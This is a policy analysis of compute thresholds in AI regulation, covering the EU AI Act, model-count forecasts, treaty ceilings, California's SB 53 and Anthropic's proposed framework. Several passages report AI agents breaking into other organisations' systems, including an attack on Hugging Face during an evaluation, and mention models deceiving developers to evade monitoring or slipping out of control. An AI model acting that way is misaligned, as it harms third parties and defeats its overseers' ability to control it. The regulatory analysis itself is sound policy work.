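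Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90 per cent of it went into models at least a tenth the size of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra. That share came to 1.22 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for about six models the size of GPT-4. Their program drew models at random in each size range until the compute for that range ran out, then counted how many exceeded each threshold. They ran it 1,000 times. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

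| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP, total by year's end | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

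The median number of models above 10^25 FLOP grows by 32 in 2026 and by 48 in 2028, so a regulator would need more staff each year to keep up. But the European Commission's caseload could differ from these totals, because they include models that developers release only in China and leave out modified versions that might count separately.

Kumar and Manning tested their method on the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every true count fell within their predicted ranges. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because they had fitted the method to data from those years. The method did somewhat better on 2024, predicting 23 models above 10^25 where Epoch AI's data showed 24, though they had supplied the size of that year's largest model.

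The forecast for 10^26 looks less reliable. Epoch AI forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its slow scenario and 80 in its fast one, and more than 200 by 2030. The two forecasts roughly agree, but they draw on the same database and both assume that developers will keep making their largest runs larger. If other leading companies have stayed below 10^26 as often as Anthropic says it has, both forecasts are probably too high. Only two models in Epoch AI's list have estimates above 10^26, and Epoch AI labels the estimate for one of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, as speculative.

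In their last row, Kumar and Manning count models by their distance from the largest training run instead of against a fixed number. The median stays at 14 to 16 models a year because the cutoff rises with the largest run, but a single company can change which models are covered by training a larger one. After Grok-3, a cutoff at a tenth of the largest run would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Only six of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gives a figure exceed that, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are not among them.

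### Performance for leaders, access for everyone else

In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93 per cent accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, trace such falls to cheaper computation and better algorithms, and describe the combination with a simple formula:

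p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h converts that money into operations, and f_a converts the operations into performance, p. Both functions improve over time.

A compute threshold is set in operations, so better algorithms and cheaper chips affect it differently. Better algorithms make a model trained with 10^25 operations more capable, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Cheaper chips don't change what such a model can do, but they let more developers afford to train one. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that this may justify raising the threshold to reduce the burden on small developers and the regulator, but they point out that society then accepts more risk.

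Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so developers with the biggest budgets move ahead again. Large investors therefore tend to discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones. Medium-sized companies follow, and eventually individuals can train models with the same abilities. By then, the leaders have found others.

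How soon developers with less compute can reproduce a dangerous ability depends heavily on how fast training efficiency improves. Suppose the ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. A developer that can use only 10^24 FLOP needs a hundredfold gain in efficiency to reproduce it, which takes about 4.2 years if efficiency triples each year and 2.6 years if it grows sixfold. Cheaper chips, distillation, theft, or a leading company's decision to publish its model's parameters would shorten the wait.

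On this account, a threshold that tracks the frontier lets the regulator learn about a danger while only a few companies can produce it, which gives governments a few years to prepare. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their stronger models to build defences, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker one helped design.

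Frontier models give no early warning of a danger that first appears elsewhere. Specialised biological models are the obvious example. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train. The early-warning argument is also about companies with large budgets, which may now find a new ability in a fairly small training run. The argument therefore supports close oversight of those companies more strongly than it supports a high compute threshold.

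Lowering a compute threshold to keep covering models with a given dangerous capability works only for so long. Once hundreds of small developers can train such a model, a regulator can't examine them all, and protection has to come mostly from defences against misuse. Heim and Koessler add that better defences reduce how far the threshold needs to fall. If society copes better with attacks, a model with the same capability does less harm, so the rate of algorithmic improvement is only an upper limit on how fast the threshold should fall. The threshold could even rise if regulators learn that the models it covers are harmless.

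### Ceilings that would have to fall

Proposed treaties that would ban training above a compute ceiling are the strictest attempts to keep AI below a fixed level of capability, because a single violation might be irreversible. An early proposal, *Taking control* (2023), recommended a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, which an international body would update as techniques changed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed the same figure two years later. If training efficiency had tripled each year, the ceiling would have had to fall ninefold over that period, to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, to keep out the same capabilities.

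The draft by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would prevent anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until researchers know how to do so safely. Below the ceiling, any training run above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Further training of an existing model would be limited to 10^23 FLOP, because many existing models already exceed 10^24 and a company could otherwise keep improving them. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero used more than six times that limit.

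MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that these limits are a response to fundamental uncertainty about how much compute is dangerous. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses that need further study.

The draft also requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that if efficiency improves threefold a year, this limit must fall at the same rate. Starting from 16 chips, it would fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, monitoring that Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

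To avoid this, Scher and colleagues would try to stop algorithmic progress by banning research into more efficient training methods. Monitored runs could use only techniques on an approved list. They admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but a ceiling on compute alone would let AI keep advancing through better algorithms. Some advances also come too suddenly for scheduled reductions in the ceiling to keep up. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

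If efficiency improves anyway, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower the ceiling at once in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it, and the council's first members, the United States and China, would each have a veto. Either country could therefore block a lasting reduction, and the one that gained more from the new methods would have a reason to do so.

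Another serious objection to a lower ceiling is that it would be harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could still supervise known facilities and track new chips, though at greater cost. Finding hidden computers would become unworkable first, because smaller facilities are harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings. A research ban would slow the growth of this problem but would itself be difficult to police. Scher and colleagues think a ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

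Other critics doubt that compute is a sound basis for a ban. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that some researchers want thresholds that combine several measures, because scaling laws are only observed regularities. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do but say nobody can confidently predict that before training. They acknowledge that their plan would fail if someone found a way to build dangerous AI with little compute.

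The plan would also give governments considerable power over chips, training runs and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling the most powerful technology. That is a reason to want some public control, but it doesn't show that two governments would use these powers well for what may be decades. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. MIRI was still proposing it in its May 2026 *Summary*.

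## Will the European Union move its threshold?

The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP itself, whereas changing a tonnage in the Seveso directive takes new legislation. France and Germany have asked for a higher threshold, and prominent researchers have also supported a revision. But the threshold was still 10^25 after legislators amended the Act in July 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have changed it since.

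### How the Commission could change the number

Under Article 51(3), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts to amend the threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. Revision is therefore mandatory, but the Commission decides when it is necessary. It has no deadline for reviewing the threshold, whereas the first Seveso directive had a deadline for its review.

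Article 51(3) gives two examples of developments that might justify changing the threshold, "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, and cheaper computation can be a reason to raise it. The definition of high-impact capabilities is more helpful because it covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The Act therefore aims to track the frontier, and the threshold should follow the compute that the most advanced models use.

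Article 97 sets out the procedure. Its current wording is in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's copy of the July amendments. Once the Commission has adopted a delegated act, the European Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. The act takes effect sooner if both say they will not object. Under the EU treaties, an objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council, so France and Germany could not block a change by themselves. Both institutions can accept or reject a delegated act, but neither can rewrite it.

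If the Commission notified a new threshold on 1 March 2027, it would normally take effect three months later, in June, or six months later, in September, if the period were extended. The equivalent periods under Seveso III are two and four months. Six months is a long time in AI because, if training methods become three times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by about 42 per cent in that time.

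The Commission has this power for five years from 1 August 2024. It then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke it at any time.

The Commission may amend the thresholds and add benchmarks and indicators, but only in response to technological developments. If it raised a threshold just to help European companies, a challenger would have a good case before the EU's Court of Justice. Governments that wanted to exempt small developers by revenue, as California partly does, would probably need to pass a new law.

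### Reaching models below the threshold

A model can be in the stricter tier without exceeding 10^25 FLOP. Article 51 also covers any model that has high-impact capabilities according to "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks. Article 52 requires the developer of such a model to notify the Commission too, within the same two weeks. Read literally, these articles require a developer that trains one of the world's best models with 5 × 10^24 FLOP to report itself.

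DeepSeek-V3 came close to that description in December 2024, before these duties applied. But Article 51 does not name any tests or scores, so a developer that does not want to notify can argue that nobody has yet agreed on the appropriate tools. The Commission could weaken that argument by adding benchmarks through a delegated act.

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. It has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, training compute, input and output types, benchmark performance, and how widely the model is used. A model counts as having a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, and the number of registered end-users also matters. These user figures are available only after release, but they let the Commission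 respond to a model that becomes important because it is popular.

A scientific panel can prompt a designation by sending the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model it suspects of posing a concrete risk at EU level. The panel has 60 experts, according to the Arab 48 news report *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission does not have to follow an alert, and it can act without one. Outside researchers can also benchmark public models and draw attention to the results.

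After a designation, the developer must wait six months before asking the Commission to reconsider, and the request must give detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

### Arguing that a model should be let out

A developer whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can try to rebut the presumption, but Article 52 makes this difficult. The developer must show, with "sufficiently substantiated arguments", that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission is not persuaded, the model stays in the stricter tier. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and does not suspend the developer's duties in the meantime.

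Developers submit these arguments with their notification, which may be due before training starts, so they may have only forecasts of the model's capabilities. A developer whose rebuttal fails can't use the procedure for reconsidering a designation, because it applies only to models that the Commission has designated.

Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP using mediocre methods, and the result is well behind the leading models. By the Act's definition, it should not be in the stricter tier. But it may not be exceptional, and there will be many more models like it as computation gets cheaper. The Commission could interpret the clause generously and exempt them one by one, but that would take up the staff time that a threshold is supposed to save.

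### What the Commission has done so far

In the summer of 2025 a revision looked likely. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief member states on its plans at the European AI Board meeting on 18 September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers and a prominent voice on AI's dangers, supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already had a rebuttal mechanism, so they presumably wanted one that was easier to use.

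They agreed that the threshold was out of date, but for different reasons. A government worried about its industry's costs and a scientist worried about catastrophe may both want to revise it and still disagree about the new figure.

Bertuzzi also reported that the Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law. The resulting "omnibus" regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026, did leave the threshold unchanged. Its amendments skip from Article 50 of the AI Act to Article 56, so they don't touch Articles 51 and 52, which cover the systemic-risk tier. Legislators did use the regulation to reduce burdens elsewhere in the Act, by postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems and simplifying paperwork for smaller companies that make them.

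In February 2026 the Commission drew up an internal list of its priorities for the year. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises press reporting on the list, the top priority was procedural rules for enforcing the duties on general-purpose models. The review of the compute threshold was also a priority, but the systemic-risk criteria were among the items the Commission had "de-prioritised". It was unclear whether the Commission had dropped those items for the year.

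Reviewing the threshold before the criteria seems to be the wrong order, because if the Commission raises the threshold, it will depend more on other evidence to identify capable models below the new one. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one.

### Who received the first requests?

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but the press was already reporting the requests on the 26th.) The Commission said on 1 September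 that it had written to more than 30 companies about safety and copyright, but did not name them (Boursorama, *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*, 2026).

More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, which concerns every developer of a general-purpose model, but only some developers of the "most advanced" models received questions about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, explained this difference in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The requests therefore do not show that more than 30 companies have systemic-risk models. Mondaq adds that the companies asked about copyright had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks.

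The number of companies that received the safety questions would not show the size of the stricter tier either. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them for months. The Commission's spokesman said something similar about OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. According to a later cash.ch headline, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Brussels wanted information from both companies. Arab 48 reports that Chinese companies also received requests, but not which questions they had to answer.

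The safety questions covered how developers protect their models from theft by people or AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. None of the reported questions was about training compute. The Commission seems to have started with companies it already regarded as covered, so the requests give little evidence of whether other companies have counted their training compute correctly.

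A developer's duties also depend on when it released each model. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 comply with the Act. Some models above 10^25 FLOP are therefore in the stricter tier, but their developers do not yet have to meet its requirements.

### Would a higher threshold be better?

The best reason to raise the threshold is the number of models above it. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 has about three times as many models above 10^25 FLOP as above 10^26. Many models above 10^25 will be far from the frontier, and examining them would leave the AI Office less time for the models that matter most. The work doesn't grow in proportion to the number of models, though, because a developer with several models above the threshold can reuse much of the same safety plan and many of the same tests.

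The threshold now matters in practice to European developers, because Epoch AI's 2025 list of models over 10^25 FLOP includes Mistral Large 2. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would exempt that model, but it might not spare Mistral much work. Arab 48 lists Mistral among the companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which has a chapter on safety for the most advanced models, so Mistral has presumably done some of the work already. The change would spare more work for a smaller European company that passes 10^25 for the first time.

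Raising the threshold to 10^26 would also exempt some of the strongest models in the world, if Anthropic's account of its Claude models is right. Even a smaller increase, to 5 × 10^25, would have exempted GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to Epoch AI's estimates. These models could still have counted as systemic-risk models because of their capabilities, but the Commission would have had to show this without agreed tests.

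Defenders of the present figure also appeal to legal certainty, because developers plan large training runs months ahead and need to know which duties will apply. This is a good argument against frequent changes and against a sudden reduction, which could impose new duties on a company in the middle of a run. It is weaker against an increase, which only removes duties. Companies that have already paid to comply might resent an increase, but it would not disrupt their plans.

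Efficient models such as DeepSeek-V3 are a reason to lower the threshold. A threshold of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would have covered DeepSeek-V3, but also many weaker models. The EU has less need to lower its threshold because it can designate an efficient model individually. That makes 10^25 easier to defend as a first filter, if the Commission is prepared to designate strong models below the threshold and accept rebuttals for weak models above it. A tenfold increase is hard to justify until the Commission has decided how to identify dangerous models without relying on training compute.

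A change before spring 2027 is very unlikely. Even if the Commission notified a delegated act in mid-December 2026, it would not take effect until mid-March unless Parliament and the Council both waived their right to object. The incidents of summer 2026 have also made a higher threshold harder to defend politically. In October, Virkkunen insisted that the AI Act could keep up with the technology, and Arab 48 reports that she pointed to the scientific panel and to guidance for companies on evaluating their models. According to cash.ch, she has also warned that competition may push companies to release products they have not tested enough, so it would be awkward for her to propose exempting more of them from compulsory testing.

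## Why are some Americans now asking for a lower threshold?

Anthropic asked Congress to adopt a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in the American state laws, while France and Germany were pressing for a European threshold above 10^25. California's governor also asked for ways to strengthen SB 53 after AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in the summer of 2026. Some of the strongest models seem to take less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so SB 53 does not cover them. A lower threshold would fix that, but developers would still not have to report most incidents in which nobody is hurt.

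### How California is supposed to revise SB 53

In July 2025, SB 53 would still have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025). By September, legislators had removed that power to satisfy the bill's opponents and given the state's Department of Technology an advisory role instead.

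California's law is meant to keep up with the frontier of AI development. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must review the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Under the instructions reproduced in the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the first definition should cover models at the frontier, the second should cover developers who are themselves at the frontier, and the third should cover developers with ample resources.

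The department has to consider how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. It must also recommend following any federal definition that suits the law's purposes.

The first two criteria are reasons to use compute rather than capability tests, but none of the criteria is a reason to choose 10^26 in particular. If most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less compute than that, as Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says, the present threshold misses part of the frontier it is meant to cover. A threshold of 10^25 would probably cover those models, but also dozens that are well behind the frontier. The department could deal with this by recommending a lower threshold for models and a narrower definition of a frontier developer that excludes small companies.

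Public comments were due before 1 June 2026, which was before Anthropic published its proposal, before the attack on Hugging Face in July and six months before McCandlish's disclosure. The comments will not cover these events, but the department can still consider them because the law requires it to assess recent evidence.

Only the legislature can act on the department's advice. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants stronger rules, says a Californian law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. With a two-thirds majority in both houses, legislators could make it take effect as soon as it was signed. If the governor called a special session, they could also pass it by simple majority, and it would take effect about three months after the session ended.

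On the normal timetable, the 10^26 threshold would have been in force for two years before any change. If efficiency tripled each year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall to one-ninth in that time.

### The attack on Hugging Face

McCandlish blamed the 10^26 threshold for leaving the Hugging Face attack outside regulation. The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains another obstacle. A developer must report only a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

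- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

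Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and a break-in at a software company does not normally injure anyone. The law firm Baker Botts notes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that the incidents leading developers recently disclosed had caused neither widespread deaths nor damage on that scale. That leaves the fourth category, but OpenAI's agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation when they attacked Hugging Face, so lawyers could argue about whether the exception applied.

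All four categories are also limited to frontier models. If the models behind the attack took 10^26 FLOP or less to train, OpenAI had no duty under SB 53 to report it. The law only encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their other models. Even with a threshold of 10^25, OpenAI would have had no clear duty to report an attack that hurt nobody, so McCandlish's explanation is at best partial.

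Governor Newsom treated the definition of an incident as a separate problem. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September 2026, he asked officials how to extend the definition to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. Laws other than SB 53 might also apply. In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

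### What California's officials proposed in November

The state's Government Operations Agency answered the governor in a 16 November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. It recommended requiring companies to report any loss of control, even if no one was hurt, and cutting the deadline for most incident reports from 15 days to two. State-licensed evaluators would examine developers continuously and pass on their findings unredacted.

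The state could also order a company to shut down a model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* says officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it.

These duties are far heavier than publishing a safety plan, so it matters much more which companies they apply to. Public accounts differ on this. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces "baseline standards for all AI developers", whereas Wiblin describes standards for every large frontier company. The governor's order had also asked mainly about large frontier developers.

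Drafters will need a definition of that term that is broader than SB 53's but does not cover every developer. Under SB 53's definition, a rich company whose models all stayed just below 10^26 would face no evaluators or shutdown orders, even if one of those models was the most capable in the world. Covering every developer might force a two-person start-up to pay for an outside evaluation of a harmless model.

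*Trust but Verify* (2026), by Ziosi and twelve co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere, lists the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. It describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI's risks, so that later policy doesn't have to rely on guesses. The need for evidence is a good reason to lower the threshold for disclosure, because regulators learn little about models whose developers don't have to disclose anything, and a short report on a harmless model takes little work. It is a much weaker reason to require continuous outside evaluation of the same models.

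### A cap on AI-run research

The Californian report also proposes a different kind of compute limit, aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors with little or no human involvement. Wiblin reports that companies would have to tell the state each quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research. If the state judged the risk unacceptable, it could cap that share.

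This would be a ceiling that would cover computation most training totals leave out. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up less than a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. Much of the rest probably went to experiments, the sort of work that AI researchers would do.

A cap on the share of a company's chips used for AI-run research doesn't need adjusting just because companies buy more chips, but the amount of computation it allows grows with every purchase. Under a 20 per cent cap, a company with 100,000 chips could use 20,000 of them for this research. If it expanded to 500,000 chips, it could use 100,000, so the state would be allowing five times as much of the activity that worries it. A smaller competitor would have to stop at a far lower level, even if its models were just as good at research.

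Companies would also have an incentive not to label work as AI research. When a model repairs a fault in the software used to train its successor, for example, a company might call that maintenance. Wiblin considers the definition of AI research one of the main drafting problems. He also points out that Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January 2027, welcomed the report and mentioned its standards, outside verification, incident reporting and shutdown power, but not the cap.

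### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic's proposal lowers the compute threshold and adds a test of company size. In Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, a developer has duties only if it meets both of these conditions:

- It develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

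SB 53 also has a revenue test, but only to decide which frontier developers have the fuller duties. The table applies both schemes to four invented companies, assuming that all their income comes from AI.

| Developer | Largest training run (FLOP) | AI revenue | AI research spending | SB 53 | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with one mid-sized model | 2 × 10^25 | $20 million | $100 million | Not covered | Not covered |
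| Established company with efficient models | 8 × 10^25 | $5 billion | $4 billion | Not covered | Covered |
| Well-funded company with no product yet | 3 × 10^26 | None | $2 billion | Basic duties | Covered |
| Small company after one very large run | 1.2 × 10^26 | $30 million | $300 million | Basic duties | Not covered |

Anthropic's lower threshold is meant to reach the second company. The third shows why the framework counts research spending as well as revenue. The fourth has duties in California but would have none under Anthropic's framework, so the framework is not simply a broader version of SB 53.

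The size test in Anthropic's framework largely determines which companies it covers. At Clark's 2024 prices, a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research could pay for a run of 10^26 operations with about a tenth of its budget. The framework would therefore cover roughly the companies that could afford such a run, along with their more efficient models. The compute threshold mainly excludes large companies that train only smaller models or build products on other companies' models.

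One disadvantage is that AI revenue is harder to check than total revenue, which SB 53 uses. For example, a company that adds an AI assistant to its office software has to decide how much of each subscription counts as AI revenue.

Anthropic does not present the 10^25 threshold as permanent. Its framework says that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

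In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, developers would test their frontier models, publish the findings and submit to outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent threat of harm on the scale of SB 53's catastrophic risks, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the order.

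Models above the compute threshold would be examined, and the government could stop only those for which there was evidence of danger. This is close to Heim and Koessler's recommendation to use compute as a first filter.

The draft would also protect Anthropic from some kinds of regulation. It would override certain state laws, including California's, and prevent every other federal agency from suspending a model. Anthropic had a recent reason to want the limit on suspensions. In June the government used export controls to restrict the company's most advanced models, and access did not resume until 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a competing one in the House of Representatives.

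### Would 10^25 burden small developers?

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the lower threshold on 17 October. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as writing that the draft bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said that leading models take roughly 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times the proposed threshold, and that large companies can absorb the costs of regulation more easily than small ones.

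This objection is fair against a threshold of 10^25 alone. A run that size cost roughly $10 million in 2024, which a start-up can afford, and the price keeps falling. But under Anthropic's framework, that start-up would have no duties until it earned $500 million a year from AI or spent $1 billion a year on research. Until then, it would have an advantage over its larger rivals, because only they would have to pay to comply.

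Sacks's objection is strongest on what would happen "eventually." A company that earns $60 million from AI today and doubles its revenue every year will pass $500 million in just over three years. If such growth becomes common, a fixed revenue threshold could cover many companies far from the frontier, and Congress would have to raise it, as it did with the $50 billion threshold for banks. Even so, companies of that size can afford to test their models.

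Sacks may also have been objecting to the wording of the bill, which was still a private draft in November. Baker Botts attributes the size test to the June framework and does not say whether the bill contains it. Anthropic told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals, so the bill probably includes the test. If the drafters left the size test out, Sacks is right about the burden.

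His comparison with 10^27 is less persuasive. Some of the largest models may well have taken that much compute to train, but if McCandlish is right, other frontier models took less than a tenth of it. A threshold set just below the largest training runs would put little burden on small developers, but it would also miss strong models made by some of the industry's richest companies.

### Where things stood in December 2026

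CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains that most American bills combine a high compute threshold with a size test based on cost or revenue, while the EU has a lower threshold and can designate individual models. Anthropic's framework combines the EU's compute threshold with an American-style size test. Competing proposals in Congress have put more emphasis on size or on other questions.

The House bill that Bullock preferred is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the summer of 2026 by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. According to thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, its full licensing scheme would apply only to companies with very large revenues and AI spending. One early critic conceded that the bill would not kill open-source AI but called it awful because the regulator could move the thresholds. thezvi rejects this objection, arguing that no bill can both deal with catastrophic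 risks and guarantee that open models will never face a hard restriction. Still, SB 53's opponents won a similar argument in 2025, when California took away the Attorney General's power to adjust the bill's scope. People who might accept a threshold today have reason to worry about how a later official would change it, but a threshold that no official can change will go out of date sooner.

Trahan published a new version of the bill in November. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that this version would set a federal floor for AI legislation and add recursive self-improvement to its list of catastrophic risks. In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have drafted their own bill.

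OpenAI published a proposal for federal rules in June, eight days before Anthropic published its framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal specified how federal law would override state law in far more detail than how to define or measure the thresholds. A company can support federal regulation like this without committing to a specific threshold.

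On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for stricter legislation. It includes a possible 60-to-90-day wait before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Representative Greg Casar replied that Congress should instead ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to do so. A developer planning a training run could not tell from that phrase alone whether the ban applied.

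In early December the threshold in California, New York and Illinois was still 10^26. Wiblin thought Congress did not yet have the votes to pass strong rules over a presidential veto. If Congress adopted 10^25 but left SB 53 in force, California's Department of Technology would have to recommend the same figure, as long as that figure suited SB 53's purposes. The California legislature was due back on 7 December, more than three weeks before the deadline for the department's first recommendations.

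## Which lessons from other industries carry over to training compute?

Legislators can easily copy the form of a threshold from another industry, but the lessons learned from using it apply only to the extent that training compute resembles what it measures, such as tonnes of chlorine, dollars of bank assets or the speed of a computer. The entries in this table are judgments based on how each kind of law has worked.

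| | Chemicals and radioactive material | Bank assets | Exported computers | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the danger per unit stable? | Yes, for a given substance and form | No, it depends on the assets | No | No |
| Can anyone calculate harm from the quantity? | Yes for radiation and blasts, partly for poisons | No | No | No |
| Do accidents test the threshold? | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Rarely so far |
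| Can an inspector measure the quantity? | Yes, on site | Yes, from the accounts | Yes, except for clusters | Only with the developer's records |
| Does the danger stay in one place? | Mostly | No, losses spread | No, buyers can move machines | No, anyone with the file can copy it |
| How fast does the quantity grow? | Hardly at all | Moderately | Fast | Very fast |

### Tonnes and operations

As training methods improve, the same amount of compute can produce a more capable model, so a threshold meant to catch models of a given capability has to fall. Chemical thresholds would have a similar problem if chlorine became three times as poisonous each year. Legislators would have to cut its upper-tier threshold from 25 tonnes to less than 1 tonne within three years to guard against the same accident.

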